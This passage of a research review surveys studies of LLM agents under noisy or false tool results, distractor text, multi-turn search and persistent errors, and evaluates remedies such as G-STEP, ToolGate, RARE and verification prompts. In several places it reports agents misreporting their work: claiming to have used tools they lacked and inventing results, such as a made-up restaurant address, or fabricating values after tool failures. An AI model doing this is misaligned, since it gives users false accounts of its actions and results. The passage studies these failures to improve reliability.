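| With search, average of seven methods | 43.6 | 38.5 | 5.8 | −0.6 |
| Without search | 23.0 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Scores fell by a total of 5.1 points with search and 4.0 without it, but these losses were 11.7% and 17% of the original scores, respectively. The results therefore don't clearly show that search makes models more vulnerable over several turns.

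With search, rewording accounted for the whole average loss, and spreading the question over several turns helped slightly. Each turn added another search, which could find evidence that a single search had missed. The scoring also counted the best answer in each conversation, so more turns meant more attempts.

Despite these advantages, the multi-turn version of a question still scored 11.6 points lower when Handa and Azad compared only conversations in which all the necessary passages had been retrieved for both versions. The rewording could explain some of that gap, but the models evidently had trouble combining evidence that arrived at different times.

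The newer models differed widely in how many points they lost over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores and lost 5.4 points, which was about average. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

### Errors that outlast the turn

Agents that edit files or databases can leave errors there as well as in their context, and these errors can go unnoticed for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In a run from another source, an agent spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never restored an account that had been renamed during the run.

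Most errors don't decide the outcome. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, about 7.6 per run, but only one per run was critical. Longer runs contained more errors, but this isn't evidence of carry-over, because a constant error rate would produce the same pattern.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents deal with errors that remain in the outside world. In one experiment, they paused an agent just after it had changed some data in an everyday application. They then varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the tool reported success or failure, and GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over.

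| State of the data | Tool reported success | Tool reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change had not taken effect | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| Change had taken effect | 49% | 38% |

One false report lowered the completion rate by 17 percentage points when a failure was reported as a success, and by 10 when a success was reported as a failure. The agents often compensated for a missing change, sending the request again in 53% of the runs with a false success report, compared with 10% when the report was true. The failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, so its wording may explain part of the difference, in addition to its accuracy.

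A second experiment used 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. A new agent then took over. It got 51% of the next few entries right when given a neutral note, and 66% when the note identified the mistake and gave the right value. In another version, Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The share of correct entries then fell from 50% to 44%.

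Self-conditioning alone would predict the opposite, because the rewritten history contains one fewer mistake. An agent that sees no mistake has less reason to go back and fix it, which may explain some of the loss. But nearly two-thirds of the loss was in other grid entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it.

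## Evidence across model sizes and generations

Most of the experiments used small or older models, so the losses they measured might disappear as models improve. A stronger model might handle tool calls better, which would narrow the gap between chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use. It might also lose less accuracy to distractors, or accept fewer false tool results. Progress on one of these doesn't guarantee progress on the others, and most studies measure only one.

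### The gap at two model sizes

In Zhang and colleagues' tool-use-tax study, reasoning alone outscored the tool-using agent on GSM8K by 33.4 points with Qwen3-4B and 15.6 points with Qwen3-32B. The gap roughly halved because the agent gained 24 points with the larger model, while reasoning alone had much less room to improve and gained only 6. The ratio of mistakes fell less, with the agent making 3.3 times as many as reasoning alone at 4B and 2.8 times as many at 32B.

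The loss also came at a different stage in the larger model. Zhang and colleagues found that the smaller model lost almost nothing until it had a tool to call, whereas the larger one lost 12.8 points as soon as the prompt changed to the tool-calling style. There is no obvious reason for a larger model to be more sensitive to a prompt. *The Format Tax* found the opposite on competition mathematics, where requesting JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy slightly more than Qwen3-32B's. Since rewording the instructions can change a model's accuracy by tens of points, the 12.8-point loss may be specific to the one prompt that Zhang and colleagues used.

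Extra turns helped only the smaller model, perhaps because it had more early mistakes to correct. But two sizes of one model family aren't enough to establish a trend. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 14.1 points, which doesn't help show the effect of size because OpenAI has not published how large the model is.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers further evidence that more capable models make fewer mistakes when calling tools. It tested twelve models on long permutation problems, with and without a program that solves them. The models scored 76% to 94% with the program and 17% to 42% by reasoning alone. Because the program always finds the solution, the remaining failures came from mistakes in using it, such as badly formatted requests and miscopied results. With the program, Qwen2.5-7B failed 24% of the time and o3-mini 6%.

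Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the tool on these problems, while the larger Qwen3-32B did worse with a calculator on GSM8K, so the task can matter more than the size of the model. Python also helped newer models on the combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint*, raising GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66.9% to 80.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51.7% to 72.9%.

### Model size and the fall under distractors

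On NoisyBench, the relation between size and robustness is loose. The table sets the size of each model that Lee and colleagues tested beside the fall in its arithmetic mean score:

| Model | Parameters | Fall with hard negatives | Fall with random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 36% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 45% | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 30 billion | 36% | 14% |
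| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 21% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671 billion | 25% | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Not published | 26% | 8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Not published | 29% | 8% |

With hard negatives, the three smallest models lost 36% to 45% and the other four lost 21% to 29%. There is no clear order by size within either group. The two Qwen models lost the same share, although one has over seven times as many parameters as the other. However, the larger one uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two differ less in computation per token than in total parameters.

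Differences in training could also explain much of the pattern. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the Qwen models had their own reasoning training. Isolating the effect of size would require several models of different sizes with the same design and training data.

Results on Islam and colleagues' logic puzzles also give no simple ranking of models. Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question correctly with 128 irrelevant rules, while a larger, 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model specially trained to reason fell to 65% accuracy with only 64.

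### AgentNoiseBench

AgentNoiseBench covers more models than NoisyBench and tests them as agents. Wang and colleagues count 24 models, but their results have 25 entries. These include eight pairs that compare a model with and without thinking, which means writing extended reasoning before acting.

The agents handled customer service requests from a simulated user in τ²-bench, tasks involving everyday services such as deliveries in VitaBench, and search questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset. Each agent attempted every task four times.

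A second language model generated the noise by rewriting either the user's messages or the tool results. To find rewrites that were difficult but fair, Wang and colleagues adjusted the instructions given to this generator while leaving the model itself unchanged. If *x* is the original text, *G* the generator, θ its instructions and *A* a reference agent, they looked for:

θ\* = arg max L(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), subject to the task remaining solvable

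*L* is the performance that the reference agent loses. Wang and colleagues used a strong model, such as o3, as the reference agent, then applied the same instructions to every model. This keeps the type of noise consistent, but noise designed to defeat one agent may be unusually hard for models that make similar mistakes.

The requirement that tasks stay solvable matters because an agent can't be blamed for failing an impossible task. But it is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that tool noise does so much damage because it destroys the agent's evidence. If the evidence were completely lost, the task would be unsolvable. Presumably the agent can often recover the evidence by calling the tool again or using another one.

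They also define a strict form of success in which the agent must get the right result and every step must be valid. An agent that follows a misleading tool result and then recovers would fail by this standard.

Scores fell by an average of 20.8% across all tasks and both kinds of noise. The table shows some of the tool-noise results, with the clean score first in each pair.

| Model | τ²-bench | Share lost | Search | Share lost |
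|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.53 / 0.28 | 47% | 0.17 / 0.13 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 46% | 0.29 / 0.27 | 7% |
| o3 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 19% | 0.46 / 0.35 | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 0.81 / 0.61 | 25% | 0.49 / 0.37 | 24% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, no thinking | 0.71 / 0.48 | 32% | 0.34 / 0.29 | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 0.73 / 0.57 | 22% | 0.35 / 0.29 | 17% |
| Qwen3-Max, no thinking | 0.57 / 0.34 | 40% | 0.31 / 0.24 | 23% |
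| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 0.87 / 0.56 | 36% | 0.49 / 0.33 | 33% |

When noise was added to τ²-bench, the percentage drop in score was about half as large for OpenAI's two reasoning models as for its two older models. On search tasks, the reasoning models' percentage drop was at least as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and GPT-4.1 had the smallest drop. GPT-5.2 still had the highest score of the four under noise on both groups of tasks, so it would be the best choice even though it was not the most robust.

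Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking models are generally less robust than non-thinking models, because they treat noise as meaningful and build elaborate arguments on it. Their τ²-bench results for the eight pairs don't support this. Six of the eight models lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise with thinking than without it, and the average loss was 33% with thinking and 37% without. Thinking made little difference for the other two, both Gemini models. On search, the average loss was 21% both with and without thinking.

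Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which is typically 0.01 to 0.04. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement on τ²-bench is large enough to be convincing, but most of the search differences are not.

"Tool noise" covers more than distractors. Tools that failed outright did the most harm, while incomplete and redundant results did less. A test restricted to irrelevant text would therefore probably have found smaller losses. All the models had tools throughout, so these results don't show whether the gap between chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use is getting wider or narrower.

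### Uncertainty during an agent's run

Wang and colleagues also measured the models' entropy at each step of 50 runs sampled from six kinds of task. On clean inputs, entropy fell as the agent gathered information and settled on an answer. With user noise, it started unusually high, which would make sense if the agent first had to work out what the user wanted. With tool noise, it was relatively high from the middle of the run to the end.

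This is consistent with agents struggling to reconcile bad tool results, but it doesn't show that uncertainty causes failure. Repeatedly failing to get an answer would itself make an agent uncertain late in the run.

For most models in this part of the study, noise did the most harm in the middle of a run. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are still cautious at the beginning and have few decisions left at the end. This differs from the idea that the first false result causes most of the harm, although the tasks and types of noise also differed.

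### Larger models and trust in false results

Larger models usually accept fewer false tool results. Yang and colleagues' study of corrupted tools allows six comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The table gives each model's adoption rate for plausible false results, with the smaller model first.

| Models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
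| Qwen3 30B / 235B | 81.9% / 75.7% | 42.2% / 38.6% | 52.2% / 37.9% |
| The same, with thinking | 63.1% / 57.7% | 32.5% / 35.5% | 39.4% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B / 31B | 78.9% / 66.0% | 61.4% / 22.5% | 21.0% / 20.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | 81.4% / 77.2% | 54.9% / 28.6% | 54.6% / 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano / mini | 83.4% / 72.0% | 40.5% / 23.9% | 60.4% / 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite / 3.7 Flash | 44.0% / 41.1% | 45.4% / 36.4% | 23.8% / 8.3% |

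The larger model had the lower adoption rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but the improvement was often modest, and the two Gemini models differ in generation as well as size. Differences between model families were sometimes much greater. With the code executor, Yang and colleagues found adoption rates of 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 58.0% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Thinking also reduced adoption of plausible false results for both Qwen models and all three tools. For web search, it cut the adoption rate by 18 to 19 points. It also lowered the override rate from 75.2% to 38.5% for the smaller model and from 66.4% to 44.1% for the larger one. For sub-agents, however, the override rate rose slightly.

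With thinking, the larger Qwen model had a higher override rate for search than the smaller one, even though it adopted fewer false results overall. One possible reason is that the override rate covers different questions for each model. A larger model can answer more questions correctly on its own, including some that it answers less reliably, and false results may easily change those answers.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a related difference when a tool returned no usable value. The smaller models more often invented a value and presented it as a result. This happened mainly when the tool call failed without an error message.

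### Greater deference in more capable models

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found that larger Qwen2.5 models deferred more to a tool. The models sorted research papers into 40 subjects and could call a graph neural network, a program that predicts a paper's subject partly from its citations. The model's final answer matched the program's prediction 60% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion.

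The largest model usually stopped after looking at the prediction. It made only one call in 83% of its runs, although it could also have requested a score that flags likely errors. This is some evidence that it checked predictions poorly.

But deferring to the program was mostly sensible. Without any tool, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 16% to 42% of the time, depending on the group of papers, while the program was right 30% to 71%. The smallest of the three models disagreed with the program more often, but this reflected mistakes rather than better judgement and left it 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the program.

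Wang and Vemuri argue that deferring to a tool does more harm as models improve, because a capable model has better alternatives. Their best example is a different tool that lists the subjects of neighbouring papers. On one group of papers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 81% with that tool and 71% with the neural network. However, the agent that followed the neural network did not have the other tool, so it could not have chosen the better option.

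### The newest models tested with false results

To check whether the most capable models resist false search results, Yang and colleagues gave four of them a set of 90 questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models adopted about half of the plausible false answers, compared with an average of 68.0% for the 14 models in the main test. Their override rates were also below the main test's average of 56.4%. But Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than any of them, with an adoption rate of 41.1% and an override rate of 21.3% in the main test, so greater general capability doesn't guarantee better resistance. The comparison is approximate because the question sets differed.

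The sample was too small to rank the four models. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Each model also answered each question only once without the tool, so some answers it appeared to know could have been lucky guesses.

False tool results can also mislead recent models on easy mathematics. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted at most one tool result per problem in a set of 31 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100% to 81.5%. The stronger model lost less, but each score with false results comes from fewer than 30 problems, so the difference could be due to chance. The prompt also told both models to use tools instead of calculating by hand, which would discourage them from checking the results themselves, the simplest way to notice an error.

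The way a tool presents its output can affect one generation of models and not the next. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier finding that showing a table of contents in place of a long tool result lowered accuracy for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but not for GPT-5.4 or the Claude models. In the paper's own tests with a chemistry simulator, however, all three GPT models, including GPT-5.4, left the full report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and answered from a shorter file they had created themselves.

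### Reasoning training and tools that do not exist

Reasoning training seems to make a different error more common, in which models fail to admit that they don't have the tool they need. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested for this error in *The Reasoning Trap*. They wrote requests for 296 tools and tried each in two situations. In one, the user named a tool that the model didn't have. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

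The correct response in both cases was to say that the request was impossible with the tools available. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have, it claimed to have used the tool and gave an invented address in "Foodville, USA".

The table shows how often models made this kind of error, with the ordinary version first and the reasoning version second.

| Models | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
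|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B / version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 34.8% / 74.3% | 54.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct / thinking | 3.4% / 29.4% | 24.0% / 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 5.1% / 8.8% | 46.6% / 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct / thinking | 3.7% / 6.1% | 23.3% / 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 10.8% / 17.6% | 33.8% / 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, instruct / thinking | 1.0% / 4.4% | 15.5% / 21.3% |

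The reasoning version did worse in every pair, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Some of the differences are only a few responses. For Qwen3-235B with no tool, 3.7% is 11 of the 296 responses and 6.1% is 18. But the consistency across model families is harder to attribute to chance.

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B. The errors became more common even when they trained it only on GSM8K problems, which involve no tools. In another experiment, they trained it to call tools, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. In tests with no tool, its error rate rose from 34.8% to 41.4% after training on direct calls, and to 90.2% after training to reason first.

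They take this as evidence that the reasoning step is the main cause. But the model that reasoned first also learned far more from the training. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's reached 0.28. It may have invented tools more often because it had better learned that calling tools earns a reward. Comparing the two models at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

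Inventing a tool is a different error from trusting a false result. Yang and colleagues found that thinking made Qwen3 models less likely to adopt false results, while Yin and colleagues found that it made other versions of Qwen3 more likely to invent tools. These findings can both be true, since a model that reasons at length has more chances to notice a suspicious number but may also be more inclined to find some way of completing an impossible request.

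### Models released since September 2026

No published study yet seems to have tested models released since September 2026 on false tool results, or compared these models with and without tools as distractors are added. Two recent studies of related problems come closest.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on tasks in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while making some of their tool calls fail. In one set of experiments, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, left the files and records in the correct final state in 72 of 96 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable task with a recorded outcome. Newer models therefore seem much better at coping with tools that fail openly.

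One of the faults Gupta tested was closer to a false result, because the agent received a forged confirmation that its work had passed a check that had never run. In an earlier experiment with older models, GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 1 of 24 runs with this fault, compared with 22 of 24 without a fault. GPT-4.1 met them in 9 of 24, compared with 18 of 24. In nearly all the failed runs, the work itself was correct, and the unmet requirement was usually to run a real check. The main comparison for Sol was between different kinds of recovery advice, so it doesn't show how readily Sol accepts false information.

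*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models without tools, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on questions most people find easy. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but on average they had only an 85.8% chance of answering four versions of a question correctly four times each. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models would make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. Most of the remaining errors involved images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

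## Ways to reduce the loss

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses in existing models. Most of their remedies address a single cause, such as unnecessary tool calls or false search results. Few of the studies compare the improved agent with the same model reasoning alone, so a remedy may help an agent that still performs worse than the model does without tools.

### A check before the agent stops

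In their tool-use-tax study, Zhang and colleagues designed G-STEP, a small classifier for agents that stop after too few tool calls. When the agent tries to give its final answer, G-STEP either lets it stop or makes it call a tool at least once more.

To train the classifier, they ran each model on about half of the questions in two ways, as an agent that had to begin with a tool call and with reasoning alone. They labelled each agent run using the first of these rules that applied:

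1. If the agent was right, it should stop.
2. If the agent was wrong but reasoning alone was right, it should continue.
3. If both were wrong and the agent had made fewer than two tool calls, it should continue.
4. In all other cases, it should stop.

The classifier receives 120 numbers describing the run so far. Of these, 24 describe features such as the remaining budget, signs of uncertainty, and whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. Another 64 encode the words of the reasoning, and 32 encode the last tool result. If the classifier's estimated probability that the agent should continue is 5% or more, the agent must make another call. A second version also prompts the agent to reflect in words before that call.

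| Task and model | Agent | With G-STEP | With G-STEP and reflection | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 50.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 77.0% | 77.4% | 91.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 73.2% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 86.4% | 85.8% | 87.0% | 87.2% |

Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K improved substantially, and it still scored about 8 points below reasoning alone. GPT-4.1-mini gained at most 0.6 points on GSM8K.

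The classifier may contribute little to these gains. Qwen3-4B's agent got about half of the GSM8K problems wrong, and reasoning alone solved most of those, so a large share of the training runs were labeled "continue". With a threshold of only 5%, the classifier probably forced another call on most problems. A comparison with an agent that always makes a second call would show how much the classifier adds. The further 5.8 points from reflection may come from restoring some written reasoning, which the agent's original prompt never asked for.

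G-STEP's second rule picks out questions that the model can solve by reasoning alone, but the classifier then forces another tool call and never offers plain reasoning as an option. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, switching the calculator off would have worked better than G-STEP, and a classifier that chose well between the two methods could have come closer to the perfect chooser's 90%.

### Choosing when to call a tool

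An agent can also avoid the loss from a tool call by not making the call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen3 and Llama models on 18 kinds of task. The easy versions included adding 20 and 20 and naming the capital of France, while the hard ones included arithmetic with trillions and facts about invented places. Even on the 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls.

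Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls but also lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average and by 11.1 points on hard tasks. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool often made results worse. Llama-3.3-70B described tool calls but never produced a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

Sun and colleagues had more success with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it responds. They trained it to predict which tasks the model would fail without a tool, and its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96. Depending on the prediction, the response began with either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that the model needed one. This removed 38% of the tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

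The classifier may partly recognise kinds of task that usually need a tool, such as computing a hash. It also worked on kinds of task it was not trained on, though they came from the same broad categories.

This method saves tool calls but does not improve accuracy. On easy tasks, it removed about two calls for every three questions, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. If every unnecessary call carried a large tool-use tax, removing those calls should have raised accuracy. The models could skip the tools by default, which may explain why the tax was much smaller than on GSM8K.

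In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a vision-language agent with six image tools, including text recognition and object detection. They asked the agent for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one and 9.9% did the reverse. The rest did not change whether the answer was right.

Some of the harm came from false tool results. In 309 sampled cases, the agent had the right answer before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This estimate is rough because another model judged the tool outputs, and two runs of that judge disagreed on 35% of the sample.

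ToolGate reads the text of the run and the proposed tool call, then either allows the call or skips it and notifies the agent. Liu and colleagues trained it to allow only calls like those that had corrected a wrong answer in a run that ended successfully.

| Model and training data for ToolGate | Accuracy, before / after | Calls per question, before / after | Token cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
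| Qwen3-VL-30B, other benchmarks | 70.8% / 71.2% | 2.73 / 1.00 | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, same benchmarks | 70.8% / 72.5% | 2.73 / 1.02 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, other benchmarks | 75.2% / 75.3% | 1.34 / 0.20 | 69% |

The larger model did just as well after losing 85% of its calls, so the tools evidently added little on these questions. A version of ToolGate based only on the agent's choice of tool achieved 1.3 of the 1.7 points gained in the second row. Much of the problem therefore came from particular tools, and a developer could get much of the benefit by restricting those. Asking the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile more than doubled the number of calls and cut accuracy to 60.0%.

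### Training the model to reason before a call

Developers often train models to use tools in two stages. The model first imitates example solutions, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for right answers. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how the examples affect what the model does after the second stage.

They describe that stage with an idealised equation. For a given question, let *I* be the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the accuracy of those attempts, and *D* the accuracy of the others. The overall accuracy is *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to how far their accuracy exceeds this average, tool use changes at the rate:

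d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

When training rewards only right answers, tool use grows only if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. In principle, this reward is enough to teach a model to stop using a tool that makes its answers worse.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that could zoom in on an image or run Python. After imitating examples with four or more tool calls each, it used tools on 51% of questions, but this fell to 5% after reinforcement learning. Having the tools available still lowered its score from 68.9% to 66.2%.

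These examples averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in examples with a single call. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the training with only 320 of the 2,000 examples, the tool-using ones with the most reasoning before each call. The new model scored 69.8% with tools and 68.6% without, so the tools now helped slightly.

The extra reasoning explains only part of the improvement. A model trained on a random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, calls and lengths scored 68.4%. In a more direct test, the researchers took a larger set of selected examples and deleted about half of the reasoning before each call, and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. The tools' benefit also depends on which model is used for comparison. Another model, trained on examples with two or three calls, scored 70.6% with its tools switched off, higher than any of the models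 scored with tools.

### Rewarding the model for finding the right source

Misleading text stays in the prompt even when an agent makes better decisions about tools. Lee and colleagues tried several ways to make three open models more resistant to the distractors in NoisyBench, and reinforcement learning worked best.

A model rewarded only for its final answer earns as much for a lucky guess as for an answer based on the relevant evidence. To address this, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds a second reward for identifying that evidence. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information between two reference tags. A judge model compares this text with the correct reference, and the reasoning model earns the reward if they match. On the clips problem, it would earn the reward for quoting Natalia's 48 sales but not Marcus's 30.

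The reported gains are changes in the harmonic mean, so the table also gives the ordinary average of the eleven scores.

| Model | Distractor | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards | Reported gain, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 46.6 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 43.0 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 34.4 | 40.8 | 42.9 | 36% |
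| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 36.2 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 106% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chats | 37.2 | 35.2 | 38.9 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 306% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 52.6 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chats | 53.7 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 50.3 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 7% |

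The 306% gain is measured from a harmonic mean of only 6.3. The same model's ordinary average rose by 16 points, which is still a large gain, but most of it came from the answer reward. Across the nine rows, adding RARE to the answer reward raised the average by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The reported 55% gain for Qwen3-4B appears to be an error, because the harmonic mean of the eleven individual scores is 44.7, not the stated 55.5, and the gain would then be 25%.

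RARE consistently helped, and the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell during training. But Lee and colleagues say RARE also improved performance on clean questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from general improvement rather than greater resistance to noise.

The other methods mostly failed. A prompt designed to help models find relevant passages in long texts changed the harmonic mean by −27% to +3%, apart from a large gain on the lowest baseline. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered it by 23% to 41% in eight of nine cases, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting existing skills. Fine-tuning can work in narrower settings, as it did for the small Llama model trained on GSM-DC, but that model's training and test problems came from the same generator.

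Three methods of context engineering, which means reorganising or rewriting what the model reads, removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information that the model needed. The methods use language models to do the editing, so distractors can cause errors in the editing too.

### Prompts, labels and training against false results

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on agents that received either true or false tool results. The first told the agent to compare each result with its own knowledge and the task's requirements. The second told it to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third told it to report any conflict to the user. The table shows the agents' accuracy with true results and how often they adopted plausible false ones.

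| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

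Asking the agent to verify tool results made it adopt fewer false results from all three tools without reducing average accuracy, so the instruction is a sensible default. Even with it, agents adopted 70% of the false search results. The instruction might help more where repeating a call can expose an error, which was not possible in these tests.

Asking the agent to compare results with its own knowledge reduced search adoption further but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were true. If every false answer the agent avoided became a right one, this instruction would improve overall accuracy over giving no instruction only when more than 30% of searches returned false results (3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8) ≈ 0.30). The real threshold is probably higher, because an agent can reject one wrong answer and give another.

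Labels on the search results had a smaller effect. Agents adopted 70.3% of false results labelled as low reliability and 74.9% of those labelled as high reliability, compared with 75.4% without a label. Labels naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered the average adoption rate by 3 to 4 points. Much of that reduction came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which adopted fewer false results under every label, including "High". The instruction to consider the labels may have made it more cautious regardless of the label. Reliability labels also require someone to know in advance which results are doubtful.

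Training gave only small improvements. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, was used to teach three models to prefer answers that did not adopt false results. It lowered adoption of false results by 1.1 to 4.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy with true results by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers helped one model and made the other two slightly more likely to adopt false results. Fine-tuning on successful examples reduced accuracy with true results for all three.

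Yang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. They measured the average difference between activations after false and true code results, then added a multiple of that difference during new runs. At a moderate strength, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false results and gave more right answers, with no loss when the results were true. The other two models also adopted fewer false results, but without a matching gain in accuracy. At the highest strength, all three became less accurate even with true results.

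### Rejecting bad evidence

*Don't Blindly Trust It*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested a warning that tool results might be unreliable. When 30% to 70% of results were false, the warning raised HotpotQA scores by 2.9 to 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.4 to 4.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A similar prompt in the ToolGate study also helped only partly. After a false report that an object was missing from a photograph, the model's average probability of saying it could see the object fell from 0.99 to 0.14 without the prompt and to 0.46 with it.

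The same HotpotQA study tested a filter that fetched two results for every query. It accepted a result only if at least half of the distinct words across the two appeared in both. Otherwise, the agent received a message that the search had found nothing.

| False results | Results accepted | Change for Qwen2.5-7B | Change for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | 23% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
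| 70% | 8% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

The filter never accepted a false result, yet it helped one model only modestly and harmed the other. The researchers conclude that such repairs are "fallback-limited", meaning that rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent can answer well without it. When 70% of the results were false, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27.8 points on questions it could usually answer from memory. On questions it could not, the rate fell by 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The results did not consistently meet the preset significance threshold, and the researchers treat them as suggestive.

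The filter also discarded many true results. If each result is false with probability *c*, independently of the other, both are true with probability (1 − *c*)². This gives 49%, 25% and 9% for the three rows, very close to the shares that the filter accepted. It evidently rejected a true result whenever the second one was false, so it discarded about 70% of the true results in the last row. Fetching a third result to settle disagreements might keep more of them. The filter also depended on false results differing from one another, so it could accept a falsehood repeated on several websites.

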